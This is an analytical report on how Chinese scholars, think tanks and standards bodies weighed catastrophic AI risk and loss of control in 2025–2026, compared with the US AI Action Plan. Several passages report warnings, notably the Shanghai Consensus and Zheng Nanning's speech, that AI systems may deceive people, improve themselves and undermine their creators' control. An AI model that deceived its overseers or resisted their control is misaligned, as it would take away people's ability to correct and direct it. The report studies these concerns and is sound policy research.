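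Wagner and Zhou's argument is stronger, because the case for CnAISDA's influence depends on similarities of wording. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, observed that Xi's language on monitoring and early warning resembled the documents that CnAISDA had handed out in Paris. But Wagner and Zhou point out that the 2021 ethics guidelines and a national emergency plan revised that February already referred to similar mechanisms, so Xi's staff did not need the Paris documents. Singer also traced Xi's description of AI as a public good to the IDAIS statements. However, the scientists had used the phrase for AI *safety*, while Xi used it for AI itself. He followed it with a promise to help poorer countries build up their technology, which makes it an argument for spreading AI faster.

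Because of the April session, any Chinese scholar could safely call the risks of AI unprecedented and cite Xi. He had not said what the risks were, so scholars could claim his authority whether they wanted to write about loss of control or cared only about deepfakes.

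## Responses to the US AI Action Plan: July to September 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in his first week in office. Its introduction describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and refers to the space race (quoted in *Noteworthy*, 2025, an annotated edition by the Washington think tank CNAS). The next day, Yoo (2025) reported in *In Asia, US AI Plan viewed as continuation of China-focused strategy* that experts around the region saw the plan as a predictable extension of Trump's competition with China.

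AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the recommendations, which come under three headings. The first is mostly deregulation. Federal agencies should find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and consider a state's AI laws before giving it AI-related funding. The second is infrastructure. The White House wanted to exempt data centres from some environmental reviews, open federal land to them, expand the power grid and bring chip manufacturing back to America. The third concerns other countries. American companies should sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software, while the US government should tighten its controls on chip exports and resist Chinese influence in international bodies.

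The White House also endorsed open-weight models, partly for their "geostrategic value". Fu Ying had defended DeepSeek's open release in Paris five months earlier, so influential people in both countries were now recommending open weights. The US plan's passage on open models doesn't discuss what happens when users remove a model's safeguards.

Near the end of the plan, the White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...", including cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models for these risks together with their developers. It reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American models today will probably soon be present in its adversaries'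 models. The plan would also require institutions with federal research money to order synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screen both the sequence and the customer.

All this concerns misuse, and the plan covers loss of control in much less depth. The White House admitted that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed a defence research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. But its stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. No recommendation mentions an AI that resists correction, and the plan doesn't make a model's release depend on its results in CAISI's tests.

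### Who noticed the passage on dangerous models

On the day the plan came out, the American writer Bullock (2025) put the passage first and the research on control second in his *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The Chinese scholars discussed below who wrote about the plan do not mention the passage.

Many Western readers also passed over the plan's provision on testing frontier models for weapons risks, so Chinese scholars' silence about it is weak evidence that they had lost interest in such dangers. *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership*, a comparison of the American and Chinese plans on the US law and policy site Just Security, has a section on AI security that doesn't mention this testing. Hine and Floridi (2025), in *Winning the AI Race*, summed up the plan as the familiar American leadership strategy with culture-war politics added. Someone with no special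 interest in frontier safety could read the plan carefully and remember mainly the AI race and the cuts to regulation.

Chinese readers had a further reason to pass over it. In the same passage, the White House told CAISI to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, and elsewhere to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The testing programme probably looked to them like another measure against Chinese companies.

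They did not point out, though, that the two governments already agreed on which misuses of AI to fear, which would have been a useful argument for talks. China's standards committee had listed the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in 2024, and now the White House had published almost the same list. On 26 July Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, gave a similar warning about such weapons in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

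### Xiao Qian's article

Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, published her response on 10 September on an English-language website about US–China relations. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) argued that Trump shares Biden's aim of keeping America ahead in AI but pursues it by a different method, which she then examined topic by topic.

Xiao began with deregulation and somewhat overstated it, writing that the plan ties federal money directly to how lenient a state's rules are. The plan tells agencies to limit funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective, and says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Bullock also found it hard to identify any significant AI money going to the states. But Xiao was right that the plan favours deregulation. She called its approach "permissionless innovation", in which technological progress comes before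 precaution. She then moved on to data centres without discussing what could go wrong when precaution comes second, as an author worried about catastrophe might have done.

There she described the $500 billion Stargate programme, the loosening of environmental rules and a target of quadrupling American nuclear power output over 25 years. She presented the 100 percent chip tariff that Trump announced in August, and the chip factories that companies such as Texas Instruments had promised to build, as part of a revival of American manufacturing. Her account of adoption followed the plan closely. The administration thinks the main obstacle is that large organisations are slow to use AI, so it wants a "try first" culture and places where companies can experiment under relaxed supervision.

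Xiao's reading of the plan is clearest in her paragraphs on military use. She listed a proving ground for autonomous systems, guaranteed access to cloud computing in a major conflict and AI training at military colleges, then said the plan urges the Pentagon to keep refining its "AI and generative AI frameworks" so that AI development serves US national security objectives. The plan does include that last item, but under a heading about making AI systems secure by design, and the first of the frameworks is called Responsible AI. The White House's stated purpose was to protect government systems from tampering. Xiao left out the word "responsible", which made a modest safety measure look like part of a military build-up.

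She ended with the "tech right", her term for conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and dislike what they call woke culture. Several had joined the government, including David Sacks, who helped write the plan, and she concluded that the policy reflects their ideology. Her explanation therefore rests mainly on American domestic politics.

The article does not mention catastrophic risk, but this is weak evidence that she had stopped caring about it, because she also omits other subjects that would matter to a Chinese security scholar. She does not mention China, the plan's chip export controls, or the plan's campaign against Chinese influence in international bodies. She also describes the American military's plans for AI without raising the danger of escalation, which was her main subject in 2024. The article explains American policy to a general reader,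 and she seems to have kept her own worries out of it, whatever they were.

One article that doesn't mention catastrophic risk is weak evidence that its author is unworried, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a worried scholar would mention the risk in 30 percent of articles like this one, and an unworried scholar in 10 percent. A reader who starts out undecided and finds no mention should raise the probability that the scholar is unworried from 50 percent to about 56 percent. Ten independent silences would raise it above 90 percent, but Xiao had no such run of silences. In July both of her institutes had co-hosted a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, and in 2026 she wrote at length about AI risks and US–China talks.

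### The plan as a bid for power

Other Chinese scholars did write about what the plan meant for China. Cai Cuihong, a professor of international relations at Fudan, and her co-author Wang Yibo read it mainly in terms of competition. Their article, *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"; Cai and Wang 2026), came out well into 2026, so they wrote with hindsight. They argued that Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term all treated AI as a tool, and differed over how much to promote and regulate it. In his second term, in their view, Trump treats AI as a component of state power and a way to display his own power.

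They used the plan mainly as evidence about American exports. In their view, a country that accepts the full American package gets chips, data centres and models that are hard to replace once installed, and so ends up following American standards. They wanted China to keep building independent technology while taking a leading part in global governance and working more closely with developing countries.

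Cai and Wang's article is about power and self-reliance, but part of one section discusses catastrophic risk. They argued that a government that equates more advanced AI with more power will speed up development without setting minimum safety standards. In their view, companies then race, some willingly and some not, and neglect safety, which raises the risks of misuse and loss of control. As an example of the pressure on companies, they cited the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label the American developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company objected to the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

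This argument is reasonable, and the fact that CAISI's testing is voluntary supports it, but it would have been stronger if they had addressed the testing passage. Instead they wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, made the Trump administration take model risks seriously in the spring of 2026. The administration had already acknowledged such risks in writing the previous July. In 2026 it began to consider a formal government review of new models, a much bigger step than testing them by agreement.

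Cai and Wang also summarised colleagues' views of Trump's AI strategy. Pan Yuxiang, writing in the October 2025 issue of a Chinese science-policy journal, analysed the policy texts and found that confrontation had increased while ideas about governance had faded. The rest of Pan's article covered the effects on China and how it should respond. Wang Peng, also in 2025, stressed deregulation and a turn to the market. Pan's finding is probably right as a matter of proportion, since the passage on dangerous models is a small part of a long document. But a Chinese reader who relied on such summaries would not have learned that the passage existed.

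### What scientists said in Shanghai that July

The World AI Conference (WAIC) opened in Shanghai three days after the American plan came out. There China released its own Global AI Governance Action Plan, with thirteen proposals for international cooperation. Concordia AI highlighted the plan's safety measures, including mutual recognition of safety tests between countries and safety guidelines for open-source communities. It also doubted how much would follow, because the plan came from the conference and not directly from the central government. Xiao doesn't mention the plan, and the scholars writing about American policy made little use of it except to contrast its cooperative approach with Washington's.

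Zheng Nanning's speech in Shanghai was more surprising. According to Concordia AI, the computer scientist, who had lectured the Politburo in April, had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before. He used one slide of his keynote to say that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself. He argued that once AI is in charge of its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control".

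Specialists call this process recursive self-improvement. People now decide how to train the next model and check the results. If an AI system does that work, it can produce a better system that does it better and faster, and so on. Each round leaves people less time to notice a fault before the next round builds on it. The process may stall for lack of chips or because the research gets harder, and Concordia AI's account of the speech contains no forecast of when it might take off. Zheng also said that companies and countries that rush AI into use may gain a temporary advantage but will probably weaken human oversight and make the systems harder to explain.

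He made these public remarks about loss of control in the same week that the US government declared that it meant to win the AI race. Three months earlier, in April, the leadership had chosen him to brief the Politburo on AI. The official summary of that session did not mention loss of control. He may have raised it with the leaders then, or he may have come to the subject later.

Just before the conference, from 22 to 25 July, IDAIS held its fourth meeting, also in Shanghai. Its statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", warned that advanced future systems may deceive people and escape their control. The signatories called for safety assurances from developers, research on AI that is safe by design, and global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders can verify. They included Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who had also signed in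 Beijing in 2024.

The statement's remedies resemble those of 2024, but its tone is more urgent. Concordia AI noted that earlier IDAIS statements mostly placed the danger in the future, whereas this one said that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, as its chief executive took part in the meeting and signed the statement. But the quoted sentence is in the statement itself, which Xue and Fu signed six months after DeepSeek's success. The meeting began before the White House published its plan, so the statement is poor evidence of how anyone reacted to the plan.

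Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance among the more than one hundred at the 2025 conference, up from 15 the year before. CnAISDA organised the conference's first main plenary session explicitly about safety. Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia AI, published a framework for managing severe risks and a report on tests of 18 models for dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. The White House had just assigned similar work to CAISI.

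### Dong Ting on who defines the risk

Hinton also spoke at the conference. Dong Ting of CISS opened her 13 September China Daily article, *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), by describing scientists and policymakers from China, America and Europe nodding gravely as he warned that AI might surpass and threaten humanity. She wrote that they sign declarations at such events and then everyone goes back to competing. She called this a paradox and asked, "if the threat is truly existential, why can't even survival unite humanity?"

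She argued that defining AI risk has itself become a form of competition. People normally identify a danger first and then design rules for it. The danger of a nuclear weapon is plain, and scientists can measure climate change. But people disagree about whether the greatest risk from AI is mass unemployment, biased algorithms, a takeover by superintelligent machines or something else, so each party can promote the definition that suits it. In her account, the United States talks about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley's companies both the source of the danger and indispensable to controlling it. Europe prefers "trustworthy AI", where its experience as a regulator is an advantage. Companies choose the safety tests on which they do well, and each academic profession warns about the harm it is trained to study.

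People therefore settle on a story about risk before they look for the technical threat, which reverses the usual order. Dong still wrote that sound research and contingency plans are essential however people define the risks. But she thought a single global framework was neither achievable nor necessary. She instead proposed "competitive governance laboratories", in which countries would try different ways of governing AI, learn from one another's results and keep one another in check.

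Her diagnosis has considerable merit. The American plan fits it closely, since one office would test American models for weapons knowledge and Chinese models for backdoors and Party propaganda. She also applied the argument to her own government, which was bold in a state newspaper. She described the Chinese line that AI safety is a global public good as "a narrative that challenges Western dominance", though she was less critical of it than of the others. Oddly, the text of the Chinese plan in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI itself as the public good, as Xi's April speech had.

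Her explanation of the paradox is less convincing, and her own comparisons count against it. Everyone understood what a nuclear weapon does, and the United States and the Soviet Union still built tens of thousands of them. Emissions kept rising as the evidence on climate change grew stronger. In both cases people agreed about the danger and competed anyway, so disagreement over definitions can't be the main obstacle. Mistrust is a simpler explanation. Two governments may agree on how dangerous a technology is and still press ahead because neither can check whether the other has stopped. If mistrust is the problem, ways of verifying restraint, such as the verifiable red lines the Shanghai signatories asked for, would help more than a better understanding of everyone's motives.

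Dong's account of who warns about existential risk was also out of date. By September 2025 the American government was hardly promoting the idea. Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in February, and none of the plan's recommendations uses the word "existential". But CnAISDA's Chinese founders had used the word in Paris, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan had signed a statement containing it in Beijing. The theory that each country promotes the risk that serves its interests doesn't easily explain why Chinese experts keep promoting the supposedly American one. Nor does it easily explain Hinton, who, as Dong noted, has given much the same warning since he left Google.

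Whether Dong's remedy works depends on the harm. Countries can have different rules on labelling AI-generated images, and one that chooses badly can copy a neighbour a few years later. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen does not stay inside the jurisdiction that permitted it, especially if its weights are public, and a permanent loss of control would leave no chance to correct the rules. Dong could reply that she rejected only the idea of a single comprehensive agreement replacing all others, so countries could still share a few prohibitions while keeping different national systems. That would be a sensible position, but she didn't say which prohibitions, if any, every laboratory would have to accept.

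She also did not answer the question in her title. Her article lists superintelligent takeover as one candidate alongside unemployment and discrimination, and she advised the public not to be "paralyzed by doomsday prophecies". Of the texts from these three months, hers comes closest to ranking catastrophic risk lower. It is hard to call this a change of mind, because at the Brookings webinar in January she had mostly reported what other experts believed about AGI, and there is little record of how worried she was before.

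### Whom the texts blame

The five questions from the baseline separate these texts more clearly than a count of alarming words would.

| Text | Harm | Likelihood or urgency | Cause | Remedy | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plan, passage on frontier models | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction | "Near future" | More capable models, soon in adversaries' hands too | Testing | US agencies with developers |
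| Xiao | None discussed | None given | None given | None | Nobody |
| Cai and Wang | Misuse, loss of control, divided governance | Rising | America's pursuit of power through AI | Chinese self-reliance and a leading role in governance | China |
| Zheng, as Concordia AI reported him | AI beyond human forecasting and control | Self-improvement has begun; no date | AI running its own training; hasty deployment | None stated | Nobody named |
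| Shanghai Consensus, from Concordia AI | Deception, escape from control | Early signs in current systems | AI systems able and inclined to undermine controls | Safety assurances, red lines, research | Developers above all |
| Dong | No single one | Nobody can settle it | Rival definitions of risk | Competing models of governance, practical safeguards | Governments, companies, the public |

The scholars disagree most about the cause of the risks. In the 2023 paper on extreme risks, Xue and the other co-authors listed competition as one cause and blamed no country for it. Cai and Wang also cited competition but blamed Washington for it, much as Fu had in February. Zheng's warning about haste applies to anyone who rushes, including Chinese companies. Dong spread responsibility widely enough to include the scientists who give the warnings.

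As the last column shows, in their three articles the governance scholars never ask a Chinese developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or to hold one back. Xue and Fu did ask frontier developers for safety assurances that summer, but in a joint statement they signed.

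## What Chinese-language journal articles argued in 2025 and 2026

Most of the warnings from 2025 reached foreigners, because the scholars wrote in English or shared a stage with foreign scientists. In Chinese journals they give catastrophe less room but still discuss it, which suggests they don't raise it mainly to please foreign audiences. A Fudan philosopher went further in a Chinese essay than Fu Ying did in Paris.

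Searching the journals for 失控 ("loss of control") would not settle the matter, because the term has no fixed meaning. CISS (2025) reported in its bilingual *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* that Chinese-language literature had no definition of it for AI. The compilers used the everyday meaning, which is that a machine stops following its rules or people's wishes, or that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Journal authors use the word even more loosely, applying it to AI systems in general, malfunctioning weapons and the AI race itself.

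### How old a new article can be

Academic articles go through anonymous review and revision, then wait for space in a journal, so one printed in mid-2025 may have been written before the event it seems to respond to. Zong and Luo's article on DeepSeek, for example, came out the year after they submitted it.

Footnotes help date these articles, because Chinese authors usually record when they last opened a web page. Su and Jia (2025) opened the pages they cite in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the Nuclear Analogy Trap") between 9 February and 30 April 2025, so they were still working on the article after R1 came out but probably finished it before the White House published its plan on 23 July.

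In the same issue, Qi (2025) published *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), on how countries compete and cooperate over AI. Many of the dates in his notes fall in November and December 2024, while those in his notes on DeepSeek fall in February and March 2025. He probably developed much of his framework before R1 was released and added the material on DeepSeek later. The dates aren't fully reliable, since one is 11 October 2025, months after a mid-year issue should have gone to press.

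Neither article can show how scholars reacted to the American plan. Qi knew a plan was coming, because he cites the White House's February call for comments on it. Both articles criticise Americans for wanting to win a race, but they are referring to statements made before the plan.

### The case against the nuclear analogy

Su Ruolin and Jia Kai are associate professors of international and public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They published in 国际政治研究, a bimonthly journal of international politics from Peking University. Their target is the idea that governments should manage AI as they manage nuclear technology. They attribute it to Yoshua Bengio, to Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison, and to António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who asked in July 2023 for an AI regulator resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. (They say Guterres borrowed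 from Kissinger and Allison, but the article they cite came out that October, three months after he spoke.)

Su and Jia understand why people compare AI to nuclear technology. Both have civilian and military uses, both could bring disaster, and both arrived during a rivalry between great powers. Another reason is a well-known theory in international relations that a state rises by mastering the "leading" technology of its time before others do. Su and Jia reply that spreading a technology through the economy may matter as much as inventing it. They note that electrification took about 50 years to raise productivity. They think AI and nuclear technology differ greatly on this point.

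Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a few well-defined uses, whereas AI developers rely on open research and shared code, and nobody can list AI's uses in advance. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power, borrowing a comparison from Denis Hayes, who organised the first Earth Day in 1970. Hayes thought nuclear power needed a central authority, while solar power suited loose, self-organised management.

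Su and Jia's most interesting distinction is between the "information asymmetry" of nuclear regulation and the "common ignorance" (共同无知) of AI regulation. Nuclear inspectors know what the danger is but not where it lies, whereas neither regulators nor anyone else can foresee what danger AI will pose or where it will appear. Great powers can agree to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even while they compete, because they know what they want to prevent. Su and Jia see no comparable minimum agreement among them on AI. They cite a 2023 article by Jia and colleagues for the distinction, so DeepSeek can't have prompted it.

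Su and Jia then describe two errors. The first is grouping AI with nuclear technology because both are disruptive. They object that this only means each stands out among the technologies of its own period. The tallest building in a town and the tallest tree in a forest both stand out too, but they need different kinds of maintenance.

They think this error does harm in three ways. It makes AI look like a force that decides the world order, and people then treat that impression as a fact about the technology. It quickly turns AI into a national security issue, so governments come to distrust open-source development. And it draws money and attention away from other fields, one of which may produce the next breakthrough. They point out that before 2022, people doubted that AI itself would be transformative.

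The second error is to see US–China relations as another Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union led separate blocs with almost no economic ties, while today's world has several powers, and China and the United States depend on each other for trade and technology. Su and Jia add that Cold War governments built their nuclear controls partly in response to crises such as the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. AI had produced no such crisis when they wrote.

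The materials also differ. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium and large facilities, which inspectors can watch, whereas AI needs algorithms, data and computing power, which are harder to contain. Su and Jia cite the export framework that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 to keep advanced chips and model weights from China and other countries. They argue that DeepSeek's open release showed that a blockade is futile, though they avoid saying that DeepSeek broke through American controls. They also fear that talk of a non-proliferation treaty for AI would push latecomers to race ahead before the rules shut them out. In their view, some people make the Cold War comparison mistakenly but innocently, while American hawks promote it to win support for a harder line on China.

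### A rejected remedy or a lower estimate of risk

Su and Jia spend most of the article rejecting one remedy for AI risk, nuclear-style controls. They object partly because these controls might leave "truly serious" AI risks unmanaged, which makes sense only if such risks exist. A reader could accept every difference they draw between AI and nuclear technology and still think AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

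In the final part, however, they do rank extreme risk lower. They write that the analogy has led people to exaggerate the risks and fear them too much. Reassuring the public is harder than frightening it, they say, but urgent, because an anxious public could push governments into more aggressive foreign policies. In their view, experts should separate short-term from long-term risks and avoid concentrating on "superintelligence" or doomsday at the expense of more realistic present problems.

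Su and Jia give no good reason for the lower ranking. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, nobody can know that the public's fear is excessive. Someone who finds a 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe equally plausible should plan for about 5 percent, which is much closer to the alarming figure. Su and Jia advise people to learn to live with uncertainty, which is sensible when mistakes are reversible, but they hardly consider irreversible mistakes. When they summarise the view that frontier AI could bring irreversible disaster, their examples are fake news and the manipulation of opinion. They don't mention engineered pathogens, and loss of control plays no part in their argument.

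Their remedies suit the harms they have in mind. They favour tools that governments already use, such as grading AI systems by risk, auditing them and testing them under supervision in regulatory "sandboxes". They want open decision-making and a role for companies, researchers and smaller countries as well as the great powers. They suggest calmer comparisons for talking to the public, likening AI to the internet because both are decentralised and to electricity because both have many uses. They also think regulators could learn from food safety. For the electricity comparison they cite a 2019 article by Fu Ying, who signed the red lines five years later, so using it evidently doesn't commit someone to thinking the risk is mild.

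Su and Jia are right that no inspector could watch everyone who uses AI, but the training of frontier models is still rather concentrated. According to figures that Cai (2025) quotes in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”？* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides Trap'?"), the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 14 percent. A treaty that covered only the largest training runs would have few parties to inspect. Su and Jia come close to this idea when they write that governments should control the components through which AI spreads and leave its final forms alone. They don't say which components, and a few pages later they doubt that export controls can hold any of them back. They also don't discuss the remedies that Chinese scientists had signed on to in Beijing in 2024, such as registering large training runs. Those remedies borrow much less from the nuclear model than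 Guterres's agency does.

### A theory with no place for extinction

Qi Haotian, an associate professor at Peking University, sorts AI relations between countries and companies into four kinds, based on how bad the consequences could be and how easily people can identify the danger, for instance by testing. He argues that when both sides can see a danger, they can form a shared expectation of the threat and cooperate even without trust, but otherwise each suspects the other.

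| | More serious consequences | Less serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to identify | Joint precautions, as with AI in nuclear command | Joint development, as in smart factories and farming |
| Harder to identify | Race and confrontation, as with AI cyberattacks and autonomous weapons | Wary separation, as with the energy that computing uses |

Qi mentions loss of control of general AI once, as one of six existing research topics, with a footnote to Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, two Western writers known for warning about superintelligence. Later he uses the word 失控 ("loss of control") mainly for weapons and crises.

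Among these scholars, Qi gives extreme risk the lowest priority, though he never argues that it is unlikely. He deliberately leaves probability out of his measure of seriousness because he thinks it overlaps with how identifiable a danger is. The measure has only two levels, and the higher one covers medical errors, leaks of personal data and major deepfake incidents as well as military conflict. Human extinction therefore could not rank above a medical error.

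Qi's theory nevertheless implies, though he does not say so, that governments would cooperate least on loss of control, where cooperation is most needed. An AI that might deceive its developers is both dangerous and hard to identify, so it falls into the category that leads to race and confrontation. Qi does allow that better technology and more data can make a danger easier to identify and so move it into the category for joint precautions. If he is right, reliable tests for deception would help governments cooperate, as well as helping engineers.

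### A philosopher's alarm

On 21 February 2025, a month after R1's release, scholars from several disciplines met for a seminar on whether DeepSeek was "China's moment" in AI. One speaker, Cai Hengjin, hoped that research on consciousness would help bring about superintelligence. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan who studies Marxist thought abroad, wanted people to ask whether to pursue superintelligence at all. A journal printed his contribution in March, making it a faster response to DeepSeek than most academic writing.

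Wang praised DeepSeek for its low costs, its modest use of electricity and its visible reasoning, which he thought made AI less of a black box. But he wrote that the company had ended an "imperial" period of American dominance and opened a period of "warring states", with no international safety system suited to it. In his view, countries at the Paris summit, which had closed ten days before the seminar, pushed safety aside in favour of competition.

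Wang feared most that AI might get control of nuclear weapons and start a war of annihilation. He also took seriously the possibility that AI could exterminate or enslave humanity. Drawing almost entirely on Geoffrey Hinton, he argued that nobody understands how intelligence arises inside these models, that they improve while human brains stay as they are, and that a system that surpasses people in every respect has little reason to accept their control. He repeated Hinton's comparison with raising a tiger cub, and added that people might end up like the humans of Greek myth, whom the gods keep for their own amusement.

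He proposed improving AI's applications and no longer treating AGI as a goal that needs no justification. He wrote that humans must set a limit to AI's evolution if it is dangerous, and that protecting human survival must be an "absolute command". He reasoned that progress brings relative gains while extinction is an absolute loss, so he would base ethics on the fear of destruction rather than hope for a better future.

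Fu did not suggest in her op-ed the same month that developers should stop short of AGI. Wang's essay therefore counts against the idea that Chinese academics share their worst fears about AI only with foreigners. But Wang isn't a specialist in AI policy, and he doesn't say who should set the limit or how anyone would enforce it. He praises free, open models because anyone can run and adapt them, but doesn't consider whether they would make a limit harder to maintain.

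### Shared danger as a reason for optimism

Cai Cuihong of Fudan, who also wrote a 2026 article with Wang Yibo on Trump's AI policy, gives catastrophic risk a specific role in her theory. Allison's "Thucydides trap" is the tendency of a rising power and an established one to drift into war. Cai argues that AI makes the trap more dangerous for China and the United States in some ways but not in others.

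AI can shift power between countries within years instead of decades. Satellites can help count nuclear weapons, but outsiders can't measure what a model can do, so each side may overestimate the other and overreact. Civilian advances pass easily into military use. An attack with AI could disable an opponent's command systems early, which makes waiting seem risky.

She sets four restraints against this: economic dependence, the international community of researchers, the spread of power among many companies and countries, and common danger. She calls loss of control and superintelligence a "survival challenge" that all humanity must face together. No country can protect itself alone, so rivals have reason to share their methods for testing models for weaknesses, report accidents to each other and agree on minimum technical principles. She concludes that the two countries are in a "symbiotic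 rivalry", in which they compete hard but would harm themselves by destroying the system they share.

Cai describes the harm as being as serious as the IDAIS statements do, but she is too confident that it will lead countries to cooperate. Her main example is the Bletchley Declaration, which was not binding. Earlier in the year, Qi had cited the American and British refusal to sign the Paris summit statement as a sign of resistance to cooperation. Cai also suggests that when one country makes its models safer, the other has less to fear. That works only if the other country can see the improvement, and by her own account outsiders can't see inside the models. She recognises part of the problem and calls for new ways of verifying what AI systems can do.

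Cai cites a press report from November 2025, so she was still working on the article well after the White House published its plan. Publication lag therefore doesn't explain why she doesn't discuss the plan. She describes American policy through older documents, including a 2021 report by a US national commission on AI.

This article describes the race as a trap for both sides, in which each makes the other feel less safe even without hostile intentions. The article she wrote with Wang Yibo attributes the race to the American pursuit of power. Both were written for Chinese academic readers, so audience can't explain the difference. The difference may come from the subject, since the second article was about Trump.

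She advises China to build independent chips and models, help write the world's AI standards, and take a larger part in international research and open-source work. She expects openness to reduce misunderstandings, but none of these steps is meant to prevent loss of control. She uses the survival challenge earlier in the article, as a reason to think war is avoidable.

### What changes with the audience

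Chinese scholars evidently do tell Chinese readers that AI could threaten human survival, since Wang and Cai both chose to do so. The articles differ more from the international statements in the remedies they propose. At international meetings, Fu and Xue signed demands that developers prove their systems safe. In these four articles, nobody asks a Chinese company to do anything similar. Wang comes closest, but he addresses humanity in general.

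None of the five people who wrote these articles signed the red lines in Beijing, so not all of this can be put down to the audience. The CISS scholars are a fairer comparison because they publish for both kinds of reader. In March 2026 CISS issued a Chinese-language report, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (on the misuse of AI by non-state actors), with chapters by Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Qi, among others. Sun's chapter is about terrorists who use highly capable language models. In June CISS issued another, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (on AI development, use and governance in China and the United States), which opens with an essay by Xiao whose title calls AI safety a topic that US–China relations should not ignore.

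These scholars' articles for foreign readers are also openly available in China. CISS posted Dong's China Daily article with a Chinese summary, and in September 2026 it published a full translation of Xiao's (2026) article for the American magazine *Foreign Policy*, under the title *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* ("China and the US Should Jointly Advance AI Safety"). The reports are not purely domestic, however, because the one on misuse grew out of talks in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, which gave foreigners some influence on the choice of subject.

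The Chinese version isn't necessarily the sincere one, because writing for Chinese academics also brings pressures. Su and Jia, Wang, and Cai all acknowledge money from the state's social science fund. Cai's grant is for research on how technological revolutions change the world order and how to respond in advance. A scholar with that grant will naturally end with advice on national strength, whatever she privately thinks about superintelligence.

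## How loss of control was ranked: September 2025 to April 2026

In 2023 and 2024, a Chinese scholar could take a position on extreme risk just by mentioning it. From September 2025, standards bodies and think tanks began to decide how much loss of control mattered compared with data leaks and faulty code, how to test for it, and what to do in an emergency. The industry ministry's main AI think tank ranked loss of control low, while a security scholar called it one of two global dangers. A legal scholar wanted China's cabinet to have the power to halt AI development because of it.

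### What Framework 2.0 added

On 15 September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and national computer emergency centre released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, with guidance from the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that contributors included leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer think it shows how China's AI policy community sees the risks. They also think it is mainly for domestic readers, because the CAC presented it at a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later.

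Version 1.0 had already named weapons misuse and an AI that takes control from people as risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likens that version to a declaration and the new one to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages from research to everyday use. On loss of control, the drafters want people to make the final decision at critical stages, a principle they list first in a new appendix. They also recommend "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, though an off switch can't shut down copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines and might not stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.

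Sheehan and Singer call the new passage on open models the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights. The drafters warn that a flaw in a base model can spread to everything people build on it, and that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only countermeasure they propose is better assessment of how flaws spread, which does little to address the second risk. Still, an official body had listed the abuse of open models as a risk seven months after Fu Ying defended open release in Paris.

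The drafters also use "loss of control" in a quite different sense, to mean the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. They worry that terrorists could obtain it from AI systems that look up documents before answering. One of their remedies is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. That would help limit what a model learns, but it wouldn't stop the model from finding the same material when it looks up documents.

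Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote one of the Chinese expert explainers that accompanied the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that he considered the treatment of extreme risks among the framework's most important updates, and wrote that it brought "existential risks" into policy considerations, giving weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI behaviour as examples. This slightly overstates what was new in version 2.0, given what version 1.0 contained, but Hong was telling Chinese readers that officials now took these dangers seriously. In the remarks that Geopolitechs translated, the emergency centre's official spoke only in general terms of safe, trustworthy and controllable AI.

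The framework also introduced a way to grade risks by an AI system's level of intelligence, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Ten days later, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this into a formal standard.

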